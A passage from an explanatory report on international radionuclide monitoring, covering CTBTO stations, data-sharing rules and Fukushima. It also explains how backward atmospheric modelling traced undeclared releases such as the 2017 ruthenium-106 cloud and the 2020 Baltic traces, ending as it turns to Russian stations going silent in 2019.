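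Dust and smoke reduce the stations' sensitivity by clogging the filters. Tchekounang Njila and Ekimov searched the 2020 to 2024 records for samples with unusually little air. At Agadez in Niger, on the edge of the Sahara, they found 195 in 2024, more than half the days of the year. A station in Cameroon, which gets less Saharan dust, had fewer than 30 in five years. These samples are still useful, because halving the volume of air only roughly doubles the lowest detectable concentration. Wildfires can shut a station down completely, as they did at one Canadian station from August to October 2023.

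### Radioactive xenon

An underground explosion may release only gases such as xenon, which pass through a particle filter, so the CTBTO's noble gas stations need different equipment.

The system pumps air through a purifier containing charcoal, which removes water vapour, dust and other gases and concentrates the xenon. A cubic metre of air contains less than a tenth of a millilitre of xenon, nearly all of it stable. A detector then measures the four radioactive forms of xenon that matter for the treaty. Many systems count only electrons that arrive at the same instant as a gamma ray or X-ray, because radioactive xenon often emits such pairs and most background radiation does not. Collection takes one day and measurement another, so the spectrum is complete one to two days after the air enters the system. An analyst in Vienna then decides whether the amount is unusual for that station.

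CTBTO's *Nuclear Emergency Response* describes the sensitivity as enough to detect 0.1 grams of radioactive xenon spread evenly through the whole atmosphere. If all of it were xenon-133, 0.1 grams would have an activity of about 7 × 10¹⁴ becquerels. The atmosphere would fill about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres at ground-level density, so the concentration would be:

(7 × 10¹⁴) ÷ (4.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 0.00016 becquerels per cubic metre

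This is about 60 times the caesium limit calculated above, but still far below what any gamma probe could register.

Such sensitive equipment constantly detects xenon from medical isotope plants and reactors, and some of it looks like xenon from an explosion. CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis* therefore calls grading noble gas samples "a highly demanding task". *Impact of environmental backgrounds on atmospheric monitoring of nuclear explosions* (2024) finds that civilian iodine emissions substantially affect monitoring in some regions but matter little worldwide, whereas civilian xenon has major regional effects and complex global ones. The paper adds that this conclusion depends strongly on how weak a signal analysts want to detect.

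The Belgian analysts found six samples in 2023 with abnormally high xenon or unusual ratios between its forms, and judged civilian sources the most likely explanation for all six. To reduce such doubts, the CTBTO has run two transportable xenon systems in northern Japan, at Horonobe and Mutsu, and in January 2025 started a third in Fukuoka, in the south. It wants to trace the source of the xenon that its Takasaki station often detects. British analysts use a live feed of emissions from a medical isotope plant in Belgium to calculate how much of a detection the plant could explain. This works well when the operator cooperates, but a government hiding an accident would be unlikely to supply such a feed.

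Xenon alone is therefore weak evidence against a government that denies an accident, because the government can blame a producer of medical isotopes or a reactor's routine emissions. Caesium, iodine and other fission products on a particle filter would be much harder to explain away.

### The network as designed and as it stands

The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* provides for 80 radionuclide stations. All must measure particles, and 40 must also be able to measure noble gases when the treaty enters into force. The treaty's negotiators fixed the sites in 1996, though the CTBTO has since adjusted some. Sixteen laboratories support the stations.

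The treaty's 80 stations would be about 2,500 kilometres apart if spaced evenly around the world, compared with about 20 kilometres for Germany's gamma probes. The network can be this sparse because wind carries radioactive material over great distances and the samplers can detect what is left of it. According to Tchekounang Njila and Ekimov, the designers wanted a 90 per cent chance of detecting, within 14 days, a one-kiloton nuclear explosion in the atmosphere or one that vented from underground or underwater. Two weeks is far too long to wait for an accident warning, though it is acceptable for proving a treaty violation.

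By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 73 of the 80 particle stations, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It was negotiating contracts for four more and had not started on the other three. It had installed 32 of the 40 noble gas systems and certified 26. Fourteen of the 16 laboratories were certified to analyse particle samples, but only five were certified for noble gases. The Belgian summary for 2023 gives the same totals for certified particle stations, noble gas systems and particle laboratories, so these totals did not grow in two years, although the CTBTO installed five newer noble gas systems in 2025.

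The treaty is still not in force, because all 44 states listed in its annex must ratify it first and nine have not, including the United States, Russia and China. The stations operate provisionally in the meantime. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts 188 signatories and points out that on-site inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test in June 2020. The monitoring data on the seismic event in question were inconclusive, and nobody could send inspectors to the site.

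Money is becoming a more immediate problem than the missing stations. The CTBTO's budget for 2026 is $139.3 million at its fixed exchange rate, the same as for 2025, so inflation reduces what it can buy. By the end of 2025 the organisation had collected only about 84 per cent of that year's dues, compared with about 95 per cent a year earlier. It has put off replacing many instruments by extending their working lives, but warns that it cannot do this indefinitely. In 2025 it made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or might fail, including at least ten radionuclide stations, one of them at Takasaki. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the European Union expressed concern about the frozen budget and asked states to pay their arrears.

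The network also depends on the 89 countries that host its facilities, since national institutes run many of the stations. Only 50 hosts have signed an agreement with the CTBTO on how the facilities operate, and 42 of those agreements are in force. The treaty's authentication rules should make it difficult for a host to alter readings unnoticed, but they cannot stop a host from withholding them. In 2019, several stations in Russia stopped transmitting after a fatal explosion there.

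### The Ring of Five

National laboratories in Europe run a much denser collection of sensitive samplers for their own purposes. Many collect particles for a week at a time, which lowers the detection limit further but delays the results and makes them harder to match to the wind at a particular hour.

Scientists at these laboratories share unusual results through an informal group called the Ring of Five. The International Union of Radioecology, which made it one of its task groups, traces it to a series of unexplained detections in northern Europe from 1983 to 1985. China had carried out the last atmospheric nuclear test in 1980, and as the debris faded, smaller releases became easier to notice. Swedish and West German scientists began looking for the sources together, and colleagues in Finland, Norway and Denmark joined them. Whoever detected something unusual telephoned the other laboratories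 in a circle, using a list that included home numbers.

The group kept its name as it grew to about 70 people in some 20 countries, and moved from telephone to fax and then to e-mail. It usually has little to do, but it acted in 1998 after a release from a smelter in southern Spain, and in 2011 and 2012 after iodine-131 appeared in several countries. Its laboratories were the first to detect the Fukushima plume in Europe, and they supplied most of the European air measurements after that accident.

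IUR describes the arrangement as independent of any government or international authority. Most members work for governments, including scientists at BfS and at the Finnish and Norwegian radiation authorities, but they can exchange information independently. A scientist who finds something strange can ask colleagues abroad about it without waiting for a ministry to send a formal notification. *The European Trace Survey Stations Network for Monitoring Airborne Radioactivity* (Masson, 2014) also describes the arrangement as an informal club for passing on information quickly.

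This makes the group well suited to weak, unexplained detections, for which official channels often have no procedure. Members discuss measurements with people who know the instruments, and can compare samples from several countries before anyone makes an accusation. But the group has no duty to inform the public, and only members can see its web pages. It also has few members outside Europe, so it can do little about a release that never reaches Europe.

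### Who may see the treaty data

The Protocol entitles every member state to "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all the system's data, raw or processed. CTBTO stresses that the data belong to the states. Signatories already have this access while the system runs provisionally. A small country with no stations can examine the same spectra as the United States if it has people who can read them.

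Many signatories do not have working access to the monitoring data. Since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 signatories set up or revive a national data centre, and another 13 open or reactivate the accounts they need to see the data.

Researchers outside this system need permission to use its data. CTBTO's *vDec* describes a scheme that gives them data for approved scientific projects. At the end of 2025 the scheme had 28 active contracts, with 60 users in 13 countries. CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022) sets stricter terms for organisations that do scientific work for the CTBTO. These organisations receive only the data they need and may not share it. They must send any publication to the CTBTO in advance, and the CTBTO has five working days to object. They may not see bulletins in which the data centre has applied its criteria for screening out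 events that look natural or non-nuclear.

None of these arrangements gives journalists or the public access to current readings, and until 2011 the CTBTO had no mandate to share radionuclide data from an accident even with the IAEA.

### March 2011

An earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. The next day the CTBTO station at Takasaki, about 200 kilometres away, began detecting iodine-131, caesium-137 and xenon-133. Stations in eastern Russia detected the plume by 14 March, and it reached the west coast of the United States two days later.

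The CTBTO sent its findings to member states every day but could not publish them. It was allowed to release radionuclide data about nuclear tests, and after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 the member states had agreed to let it supply seismic and underwater sound data to tsunami warning centres. They had never made a similar agreement for nuclear accidents. Butler reported the restriction at the time in *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out*, and found that Austria intended to publish summaries anyway. Gerhard Wotawa of the Austrian weather service believed Austria had the right to do so. Lars-Erik De Geer of the Swedish Defence Research Institute, a member of the Ring of Five, thought Swedish law gave Sweden the same right but called the question a "grey zone".

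On 17 March the IAEA and the World Health Organization asked to use the data, and the CTBTO began sharing its readings and analyses with both. When it announced the decision, the CTBTO said that 120 member states were already using their access and that experts at more than 1,200 institutions were receiving its data. Representatives of the two organisations and the World Meteorological Organization attended a CTBTO briefing for member states, according to the CTBTO's *International organizations to re-assess nuclear emergency response framework*.

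The readings were reassuring about health outside Japan. In remarks the CTBTO published a year after the accident, Japan's ambassador in Vienna, Toshiro Ozawa, credited the organization with showing member states that the concentrations were far below harmful levels. The ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 also confirmed that the material came from a damaged reactor.

The data were a poorer guide to conditions inside the plant. De Geer told Butler that the samples contained plenty of iodine, caesium and xenon but no high levels of less volatile elements such as zirconium and barium, which Chernobyl had released. Butler reported this as a sign that no large meltdown had yet occurred. In fact the fuel in three reactors had melted or was melting, as the operator acknowledged two months later, but most of the less volatile material stayed inside the plant. Because air samples can only show what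 has escaped, they could have disproved a Japanese government denial of a release, but not a denial that the fuel had melted.

Radioactive air also surrounded the building at Takasaki, and filters picked up contamination while staff handled them, which spoiled some of the first data. More distant stations did not have this problem. Equipment designed to detect a few microbecquerels per cubic metre can be difficult to use close to a major accident, where an ordinary gamma probe works well.

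The temporary arrangement with the IAEA became permanent in stages. In 2012 the CTBTO joined the committee that coordinates international organisations' response to radiation emergencies and became a sponsor of their joint plan. On 30 June 2016 it signed a practical arrangement with the IAEA (CTBTO, 2016). In an emergency the CTBTO now provides real-time particle and noble gas data, "including confirmation of no detection". A null result from a working station downwind is useful because it can show that a rumoured release was small or did not happen. Afterwards the CTBTO supplies concentrations from its worldwide network and advice on how the material spread.

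Under the arrangement, other international organisations receive the data, but no one is required to publish them. The arrangement applies in an emergency, so it is unclear how quickly it would operate if the state concerned denied there was one.

### For and against open data

De Geer, who once headed the CTBTO's radionuclide development unit, told Butler that all the data should be "totally open". He said certain member states wanted everything classified, and that even releasing data for tsunami warnings had taken years of discussion.

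The main argument for confidentiality is that the network depends on governments' consent. They agreed to host the stations and pay for them in order to detect nuclear explosions. The same filters and xenon detectors also record emissions from their reactors, isotope plants and laboratories, and some governments may not want everyone to examine that data. A host government worried about this could delay repairs or stop sending data, and everyone would then lose the station's readings, including any that could reveal an explosion.

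Raw readings are also easy to misunderstand. Someone who saw the readings from the contaminated Takasaki filters without an explanation might have greatly overestimated the radioactivity in the air. Civilian xenon would cause false alarms more often. Member states also have a political reason for caution, because they kept the final judgement for themselves, and a published bulletin that appeared to clear or accuse a country could look like a verdict from the treaty organisation in Vienna.

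One argument for opening the data is that the restrictions keep little secret. In 2011 the data went to 120 states and more than 1,200 institutions, so a government could not count on hiding an embarrassing reading. Austria had already decided to publish, and the CTBTO has announced unusual readings, as it did after a detection in Stockholm in June 2020. The restrictions mostly prevent outsiders from making a full check. If a government publishes only a summary, a scientist without access cannot tell whether it left out an inconvenient station or picked a day that suited its case. The accused state can then dismiss the evidence as selective, and the public has no good way to decide who is right.

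The risk that people will misunderstand the data is a better reason to publish explanations with it than to withhold it. The risk that host states will withdraw is more serious, though there is little evidence so far of how large it is. By the end of 2025, 22 states had signed agreements to receive tsunami data, so members can accept sharing data for a defined purpose. But a radionuclide reading, unlike an earthquake, might embarrass a host government by showing that it had concealed an accident.

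## Undeclared releases that monitors found and traced, 1998 to 2020

In 1986 Swedish analysts took less than an hour to narrow the source of the Chernobyl cloud to five Soviet sites. Moscow admitted the accident the same evening, so they did not have to estimate how much had escaped, or when. In four later cases, between 1998 and 2020, stations in several European countries collected radioactive material from a release that no government had yet reported. Two of the sources soon became known, and the authorities confirmed them. No state has admitted to the other two releases, so the readings and the weather records are still the main evidence of where the material came from.

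### From a reading back to a source

Backward modelling starts with weather records. Forecasting centres divide the atmosphere into boxes and store the wind, temperature and rainfall in each one, typically every one to three hours. Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues (2025), in *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release*, used European records with 137 layers between 10 metres and about 80 kilometres above the ground. The smallest boxes were a tenth of a degree on each side, or about 11 kilometres from north to south.

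The simplest calculation follows a single parcel of air upwind from the detector. This gives a thin line on a map, but turbulence mixes the air, so a filter collects material from a much wider area. A fuller calculation places a large number of imaginary particles at the detector and runs the weather in reverse. Van Leuven and colleagues used ten million particles for each measurement. The wind carries them backwards, random nudges imitate turbulence, and the program allows for material that rain would have washed out on the way. After a few days in reverse, the particles cover a large region. The more particles there are near the ground at a given place and time, the more a release there and then would have added to the reading, and with no particles there it could not have added anything.

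This gives a sensitivity for every place and time, which is the reading that a release of one unit would have caused at the detector. Twice the release would cause twice the reading, because such a thin cloud does not alter the weather and its particles hardly affect one another. Contributions from different places and times simply add up. For station number i:

yᵢ = Mᵢ₁x₁ + Mᵢ₂x₂ + Mᵢ₃x₃ + …

or, for all the stations together, y = Mx. Here y is the list of readings, x is the list of amounts released at each possible place and time, and M is the table of sensitivities. The detectors supply y and the weather records supply M, so the analyst has to find x.

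Analysts can also fill in the table by simulating how material would spread from every possible source. Saunier, Quélo and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of a reconstructed source term to meteorological data and deposition scheme*, did this for 336 places and 21 days with each of eight combinations of weather data and assumptions about fallout, which took 56,448 simulations. Simulating backwards from the readings takes less computing when there are fewer readings than possible releases.

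The equation usually has many solutions, because a handful of readings cannot fix thousands of unknown amounts. Saunier and colleagues therefore took each place in turn and assumed that everything came from there. A computer then searched for the release history, with no negative amounts, that made the total mismatch as small as possible:

J(x) = ½ × the sum over all stations of (yᵢ − predicted yᵢ)²

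Finally, they compared the possible release sites by counting how many readings each site's best-fitting release history could reproduce to within a factor of two. The same calculation estimates the place, timing and amount of the release. Squaring the differences between predicted and measured values lets the highest readings dominate the result. Some analyses compare logarithms instead, so that a prediction twice the measured value counts about equally at a clean station and a contaminated one. Others calculate a probability for each combination of place, time and amount.

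The source's location is the hardest of the three to determine. *Inverse modelling method to analyze detections of radionuclides within Europe* describes the method that French researchers applied to Fukushima as suitable when the location is known, as it usually is after a severe accident. When the location is unknown, a distant source that released a lot can produce the same reading as a nearby one that released a little.

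### A worked example

Suppose that stations A, B and C all sampled the air during the same week. A measured 600 microbecquerels per cubic metre and B measured 200. C detected nothing, and would have detected anything above 10. The material came from one of three plants, called West, Centre and East, on Monday or Tuesday. Backward modelling gives the following sensitivities, in microbecquerels per cubic metre for every terabecquerel (TBq, a million million becquerels) released:

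| Release | Station A | Station B | Station C |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, Monday | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| West, Tuesday | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Centre, Monday | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre, Tuesday | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| East, Monday | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| East, Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the release lasted only one day, the reading at A rules out West on Monday and East on Tuesday, because no air from those releases would have reached A. To produce that reading, the release would have had to be 600 ÷ 6 = 100 TBq from West on Tuesday, 50 TBq from Centre on Monday, 30 TBq from Centre on Tuesday, or 200 TBq from East on Monday.

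The reading at B can be used to check these amounts. A release from West on Tuesday would give 2 × 100 = 200 at B, and one from East on Monday would give 1 × 200 = 200, so both match the reading exactly. A release from Centre would give 50 on Monday or 600 on Tuesday, and neither fits well.

Station C detected nothing. A release of 100 TBq from West on Tuesday would have produced a reading of 300 there, thirty times the station's detection limit, whereas a release from East would have produced no reading. The only one-day release that fits the results from all three stations is therefore 200 TBq from East on Monday.

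If the release could have lasted two days, the answer is less certain. Centre could have released about 36 TBq on Monday and 8 TBq on Tuesday. That predicts 600 at A, 200 at B and nothing at C, which fits as well as a release from East and requires less than a quarter of the amount. A perfect fit is weak evidence here because analysts can adjust two amounts to match two positive readings. A fourth station or daily filters might settle the question. Analysts who have neither often add a mathematical penalty for unlikely release histories, but this is their own assumption.

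Real sensitivities are also much less exact than those in the table. Analysts often count a prediction as reasonable if it is within a factor of five of the reading, and even the one-day releases from Centre would meet that standard. The null result at C would still rule out West, because a factor of thirty is too large to be model error. This is why ENEA, Italy's energy research agency, included readings below the detection limit in some of its simulations of the June 2020 traces. But a null result is useful only if the station was working and the material was evenly spread through the air that passed over it.

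### Two sources that became known

At the end of May 1998, a steelworks near Algeciras, in southern Spain, accidentally melted a caesium-137 source that had arrived in its scrap metal. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, mention detections in several European countries and give the source's estimated activity as 0.3 to 3 TBq, a tenfold range even though the site is known. The company did not notice the accident at the time and alerted Spain's nuclear regulator more than a week later. Foreign laboratories therefore had evidence of the release on their filters before the Spanish government had anything to report.

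Stations in central Europe detected traces of iodine-131 in the autumn of 2011. The iodine could not have come from the Fukushima accident eight months earlier, because about 30 half-lives had passed and only about a billionth of the Japanese iodine-131 was left. The IAEA announced the detections on 11 November without naming a source. Six days later it reported, citing the Hungarian authorities, that the iodine had most probably come from the Institute of Isotopes in Budapest, which makes radionuclides for hospitals. Hungary reported a release of 0.342 TBq between 8 September and 16 November, so the release had gone on for two months before the IAEA's first announcement.

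The Spanish and Hungarian authorities confirmed the source once they knew of it, so neither case depended on a precise model. The foreign readings mainly showed that a release had happened. A cooperative authority can then learn far more from the plant's records than anyone can calculate from filters abroad.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On Monday 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan told the Ring of Five, an informal group of European laboratories, that it had found ruthenium-106. Many European laboratories change their weekly filters on Mondays, and reports arrived from the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway later that day. The highest concentration Masson and colleagues compiled was 0.176 becquerels per cubic metre, at Zimnicea in southern Romania. This was harmless, though slightly above the highest figure in earlier compilations, 0.145. By 9 October the authorities of two regions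 in the Urals were denying that the ruthenium had come from there.

Gamma stations missed the cloud because even the Romanian peak would have added only about a hundredth of a nanosievert per hour to the dose rate. Sangiorgi and colleagues put the smallest rise that the European network could detect at several nanosieverts per hour. The fallout was also too weak to detect, since the highest official figure from the area around the suspected source, 343 becquerels per square metre, would have added only a few tenths of a nanosievert per hour.

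#### Why the source was not in Romania

Romania's own stations provided the best evidence against a source in Romania, which had seemed possible because the highest reading was recorded there. Their evidence was the best because they sampled the air over much shorter periods than most others. More than 30 of them detected ruthenium, none on more than three consecutive days. Stations in the east detected it on 29 September and were clear again by 1 October, after the cloud had moved west. The cloud was roughly 600 kilometres wide, and Masson and colleagues point out that it could have spread so far only by travelling a long way before it reached Romania.

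The short sampling periods also help explain why the Romanian readings were so high. If a cloud passes a station in one day but the filter stays in place for seven, six days of clean air dilute the result sevenfold. When Masson and colleagues recalculated every reading as though each station had sampled for seven days, the Romanian values no longer stood out, and concentrations were similar from the Urals to southern central Europe.

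They also traced the air that reached Zimnicea on 30 September back over Ukraine and into Russia. They calculated one path for every three hours of that day, and two of the paths passed very close to Mayak, a nuclear complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses used fuel. The air on those two paths was there between the evening of 25 September and noon on the 26th, at most about 500 metres above the ground.

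#### How far the estimates agree

The full calculations agree much more closely on the location of the release than on its size. *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium* (2019), by researchers at the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, identified the southern Urals as the most likely origin. Assuming the source was Mayak, it estimated a release of about 250 TBq, most of it on 26 September. Its simulated values were within a factor of five of the measured values for 72 per cent of the readings.

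Saunier and colleagues, also at IRSN, then tested how much this result depended on their modelling choices. They made 16 estimates for a source at Mayak from the same readings, using two sets of weather data, four assumptions about fallout and two ways of measuring the mismatch between modelled and measured values. The results ranged from 115 to 581 TBq, depending mostly on how they measured the mismatch. Squaring the differences gave totals about three times as high on average as comparing logarithms, because it gave more weight to the high readings in Italy. The estimated main day of the release varied between 23 and 27 September. The southern Urals remained the most likely origin throughout, and using logarithms narrowed the area to the region around Mayak.

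In a British analysis, *Source estimation of an unexpected release of Ruthenium-106 in 2017* (2020), Western, Millington and colleagues also favoured the southern Urals but reached a much more definite result, a release of 441 TBq from Mayak on the afternoon of 24 September. Their stated uncertainty was 13 TBq either way, assuming a six-hour release. Estimates from different research groups differ by far more than that, so the full uncertainty is larger. Van Leuven and colleagues, who reviewed the earlier estimates, give a range from some hundreds of terabecquerels to about 1,000.

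The papers' agreement on the location is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of them rely on the same air readings, and an error in those readings could affect them all. Van Leuven and colleagues ran a more independent test using only fallout on the ground. They selected 30 measurements from more than 1,000 kilometres away from Mayak and found that these could also locate the source, though less precisely than air readings would. They searched only a rectangle that included the Urals but left out most of Europe, so the test partly assumed the region of origin.

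The models identify only a region, so analysts need a map of nuclear sites to find the plant. Saunier and colleagues chose Mayak because it was the only nuclear site they identified in the most likely area. This method could miss a plant that outsiders did not know about.

The uncertainty about the amount matters less for checking a denial. Masson and colleagues list earlier ruthenium-106 releases from reprocessing plants, including about 0.52 TBq after an explosion at Tomsk-7 in Siberia in 1993. Even the lowest of the 16 IRSN estimates is more than 200 times that amount. If the source was Mayak, all of these estimates are too large for an ordinary minor leak.

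#### What the filters added

About 15 sites also found traces of a second radioactive form, ruthenium-103, which made it possible to date the material. Ruthenium-103 has a half-life of 39 days, against 372 for ruthenium-106, so the ratio between them halves about every 44 days. On the filters it averaged 0.00027. If it was about 2 when the fuel left the reactor, a plausible value for used power-reactor fuel, it had fallen by a factor of about 7,400. That is nearly 13 halvings:

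12.9 × 44 ≈ 570 days

Masson and colleagues, who considered several reactor types, calculated that the fuel had waited 530 to 590 days before reprocessing. Western European plants wait at least four years because fresher fuel is too radioactive to handle easily. Masson and colleagues suggest that the fuel was reprocessed early to fill an order for a very strong cerium-144 source for a neutrino experiment in Italy. Cerium-144 loses half its strength in 285 days, so a producer has a reason to start with recently used fuel. Mayak was the only potential supplier that the experiment's planners had identified.

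The explanation also fits the size of the release, since 250 TBq would be 7 to 10 per cent of the ruthenium-106 in the fuel needed for such a source. The evidence is still circumstantial, because a plausible reason for Mayak to process young fuel does not show that an accident happened there. But it does not depend on the weather calculation, so an error in the wind records would not weaken it.

#### Russia's objections

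Mayak denied being the source. In December 2017 Russian officials argued that the soil around the plant contained no ruthenium, and suggested that a satellite with a ruthenium battery had burned up in the atmosphere.

The readings contradict the satellite explanation. Material from a satellite would have come down from above, so mountain stations should have measured more of it than valley stations. On 2 October the station on Sonnblick, a 3,105-metre Austrian mountain, measured 0.17 millibecquerels per cubic metre. Klagenfurt, the nearest low station, measured 4.9, nearly thirty times as much. Stations in Bulgaria and Greece also found less at altitude. Beryllium-7, which forms high in the atmosphere, stayed close to its usual level, so there was no sign of air sinking from high up. Several space organisations said that no satellite was missing. Ruthenium-106 would also be an odd choice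 for a satellite battery, because half of it decays in about a year. The traces of ruthenium-103 make the explanation even less plausible, because almost all of it would have decayed after a year or two in orbit.

The argument about the soil is harder to dismiss completely. Published Russian measurements show fallout near Mayak, and most of the highest values came from places within 20 kilometres of it. The French non-governmental organisation CRIIRAD took eight soil samples in the area in December 2017, but the authorities did not allow it within 16 kilometres of the site. It found ruthenium in one sample, at an estimated 580 to 1,200 becquerels per square metre.

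Masson and colleagues accept that this does not prove Mayak was the source. People measure more often around a nuclear site than elsewhere, so they are more likely to find something there. The fallout was also lighter than expected from a major release, possibly because the eight samples missed a narrow strip of contamination. Ruthenium may also leave a plant as a gas and become particles only later, and researchers do not know well how much of it settles near the source. Samples from inside the 16-kilometre limit could have helped settle the question, but collecting them required Russia's permission.

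A commission of Russian and foreign experts concluded in April 2018 that there were not enough data to verify any explanation. Masson and colleagues published a much larger collection of readings in 2019. The evidence now makes a release from the southern Urals very likely and Mayak by far the best candidate, but it still does not show what went wrong inside the plant.

### The Baltic traces of June 2020

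In June 2020, filters in Sweden, Finland and Estonia collected traces of a mixture that included caesium, cobalt and ruthenium. The earliest positive sample came from Visby, on the Swedish island of Gotland, where the filter was in place from 8 to 15 June. A sample taken in Helsinki on 16 and 17 June had the highest concentrations, including 15 microbecquerels of caesium-134 per cubic metre. The ruthenium peak of 2017 was almost 12,000 times as high.

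A CTBTO station in Stockholm detected caesium and ruthenium on 22 and 23 June. All the radionuclides first identified were on the CTBTO's list of possible signs of a nuclear test, so laboratories in several countries investigated further. In *Determination of the source location of anthropogenic radionuclides*, Hoffman, Mekarski and colleagues (2024) found the mixture more typical of an explosion in the atmosphere than of a leak from an underground one. But nobody had seen such an explosion, and no station had recorded its low-frequency sound, so they did not think a test was the source.

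#### Where the material came from

In *Investigations on the source term of the detection of radionuclides*, Ingremeau and Saunier (2022) divided the region under study into 348 possible source areas and fitted a caesium-134 release from each to the readings. The areas that fitted best lay between eastern Estonia and western Russia. Simulated releases from the Leningrad region, around St Petersburg, matched every reading to within a factor of five. The release appeared to happen between 13 and 22 June. The Leningrad region includes a large nuclear power plant, also called Leningrad.

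Hoffman and colleagues identified the same site by a different calculation. The paths of the air left two plausible sources, the Leningrad plant and the Kalinin plant farther inland. A release from Leningrad could have caused the readings even if it was a hundred times smaller than one from Kalinin, and Leningrad's location also fitted the different samples more consistently. The much larger release needed from Kalinin should have reached more stations, so the stations that detected nothing helped to rule Kalinin out, as in the worked example.

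The ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 also gave some information about the type of reactor. The Leningrad plant has both Russian pressurised-water reactors and RBMKs, the design used at Chernobyl. The Helsinki sample contained more caesium-134 than caesium-137, which Ingremeau and Saunier consider very unlikely for RBMK fuel, where the ratio is typically about one half. Samples from Visby were less clear, perhaps because they also contained old caesium-137 from Chernobyl and weapons tests.

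#### Why the amount is so uncertain

Ingremeau and Saunier estimated a total release of several tens of gigabecquerels. Like any such estimate, theirs assumes that the material spread evenly through the air.

Measurements from two samplers in Stockholm show that it was not. The treaty sampler ran for 24 hours from the morning of 22 June and measured 9 microbecquerels of caesium-137 per cubic metre. Another sampler in the city ran throughout that period, and staff changed its filter during the night. The first filter had no detectable caesium-137, although the sampler could detect as little as 0.33 microbecquerels per cubic metre. The second filter gave a reading of 0.71.

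The Helsinki filter shows why neighbouring samplers can give different results. Finnish scientists placed its 15 layers against plates that darken where they are exposed to radioactivity. The plates showed a few small dark spots on each layer, from about 20 particles in all, which held most of the radioactivity in the sample. With so few particles, one sampler may catch several while its neighbour catches none. A null result is therefore weak evidence that the cloud did not pass by, and a positive one can make the cloud look much denser than it was. Hoffman and colleagues warn that dispersion models would overestimate the size of such a release.

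#### What may have released it

Ingremeau and Saunier worked out the likely material by elimination. Used fuel alone was unlikely because the stations had also found cobalt-60, which forms in the metal parts of a reactor. An industrial cobalt source would not contain caesium or ruthenium. A leak of cooling water would have released too little, and would also have contained short-lived radionuclides such as iodine, which no station found. The best match was used ion exchange resin, which cleans a reactor's cooling water. It collects cobalt from the metal parts, and also ruthenium if damaged fuel has escaped into the water.

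Hoffman and colleagues instead compared the mixture with fuel taken from a reactor. They calculated that the fuel had left the reactor about 51 days before the release, whereas Ingremeau and Saunier's resin would have been out of use for a few months to nine months. The two papers agree on the place and the probable reactor type but disagree about what escaped and how old it was. The age estimates may differ partly because fission products that build up in a resin are in different proportions from those in fuel.

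Neither paper could establish how the material got into the air. *Investigations on the source term of the May 2023 detection event* (Ingremeau and Saunier, 2025) later proposed that staff cut open a blocked resin pipe, contaminating tools and plastic sheets, and that an incinerator burned this waste some months later. The scenario, which the paper calls speculative, requires the incinerator's filters to have failed almost completely. According to the manufacturer, the filters at Leningrad reduce radioactivity by a factor of about 30,000.

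### Not knowing and not telling

A government may fail to report a release because it does not know of it or because it wants to hide it. Readings from abroad look the same in either case. Algeciras is the clearest example of a government not knowing. The steelworks had melted the source without noticing, so it would have been wrong to treat Spain's silence in the first days of June 1998 as a denial.

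The operator responsible for the Baltic traces may also have been unaware of the release. Hoffman and colleagues note that sensitive equipment far away can detect a small release that a plant's operator may not know about. By 29 June the Russian operator had declared that the Leningrad and Kola plants were working normally and had recorded no incidents. This statement could be literally true if the release came from the incinerator, which is not part of a reactor.

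Ingremeau and Saunier's 2025 paper compares its estimate of the June 2020 release with the releases that the Leningrad plant declared for the whole year. The declared amounts of caesium-134, caesium-137 and zirconium-95 were about a hundred times smaller than the estimate. If the estimate is right and Leningrad was the source, the declaration was wrong, though perhaps because the plant's instruments missed the release. But the estimate assumes that the material was evenly spread, so it may be much too high. The comparison is a good reason to ask the operator for its records, but it is too weak to show that the operator lied.

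The same paper counts 15 similar detections in northern Europe between 2014 and 2024, none of which any authority has officially explained. An operator could easily miss one of these releases. But if they all came from the same plant, it is harder to accept that its operator didn't know, because years of published foreign readings have given it a reason to look for the cause.

Because the 2017 release was so large, plant staff are much less likely to have been unaware of it. Hundreds of terabecquerels would be a substantial part of the ruthenium in the fuel being processed. This does not show who else knew, and the regional officials who said on 9 October that there had been no release may have had no information from the plant. On 21 November Roshydromet, the Russian state weather and environment service, announced that it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September.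 Its report also described winds that could carry pollution from there to the Mediterranean and northern Europe, which supported the foreign calculations.

A state could also have kept silent without clearly breaking the notification convention, which applies only when a release could matter for radiation safety in another country. The Baltic traces and the ruthenium concentrations outside Russia were far below any harmful level. The IAEA asked its members about both releases, but no country named a source.

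Without an admission, nobody outside Russia can say which equipment failed in 2017, whether workers near the source breathed in ruthenium, or whether anyone has repaired the fault. That information would be the most useful for preventing another accident.

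## Silent stations and doubtful readings, 2019 to 2026

Russia denied the ruthenium release of 2017 but could not stop foreign laboratories from measuring it. A government has more control over detectors on its own territory because it can withhold their readings. Anyone with access to the right computer may also be able to change the readings. Several Russian stations in the test-ban treaty network stopped sending data after an accident in 2019. In 2022 the public radiation map of the area around Chernobyl showed very high levels that were almost certainly false.

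### The Russian stations in August 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket engine test at Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. In the city of Severodvinsk, about 25 kilometres away, the dose rate briefly rose from about 110 to 2,000 nSv/h, according to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*.

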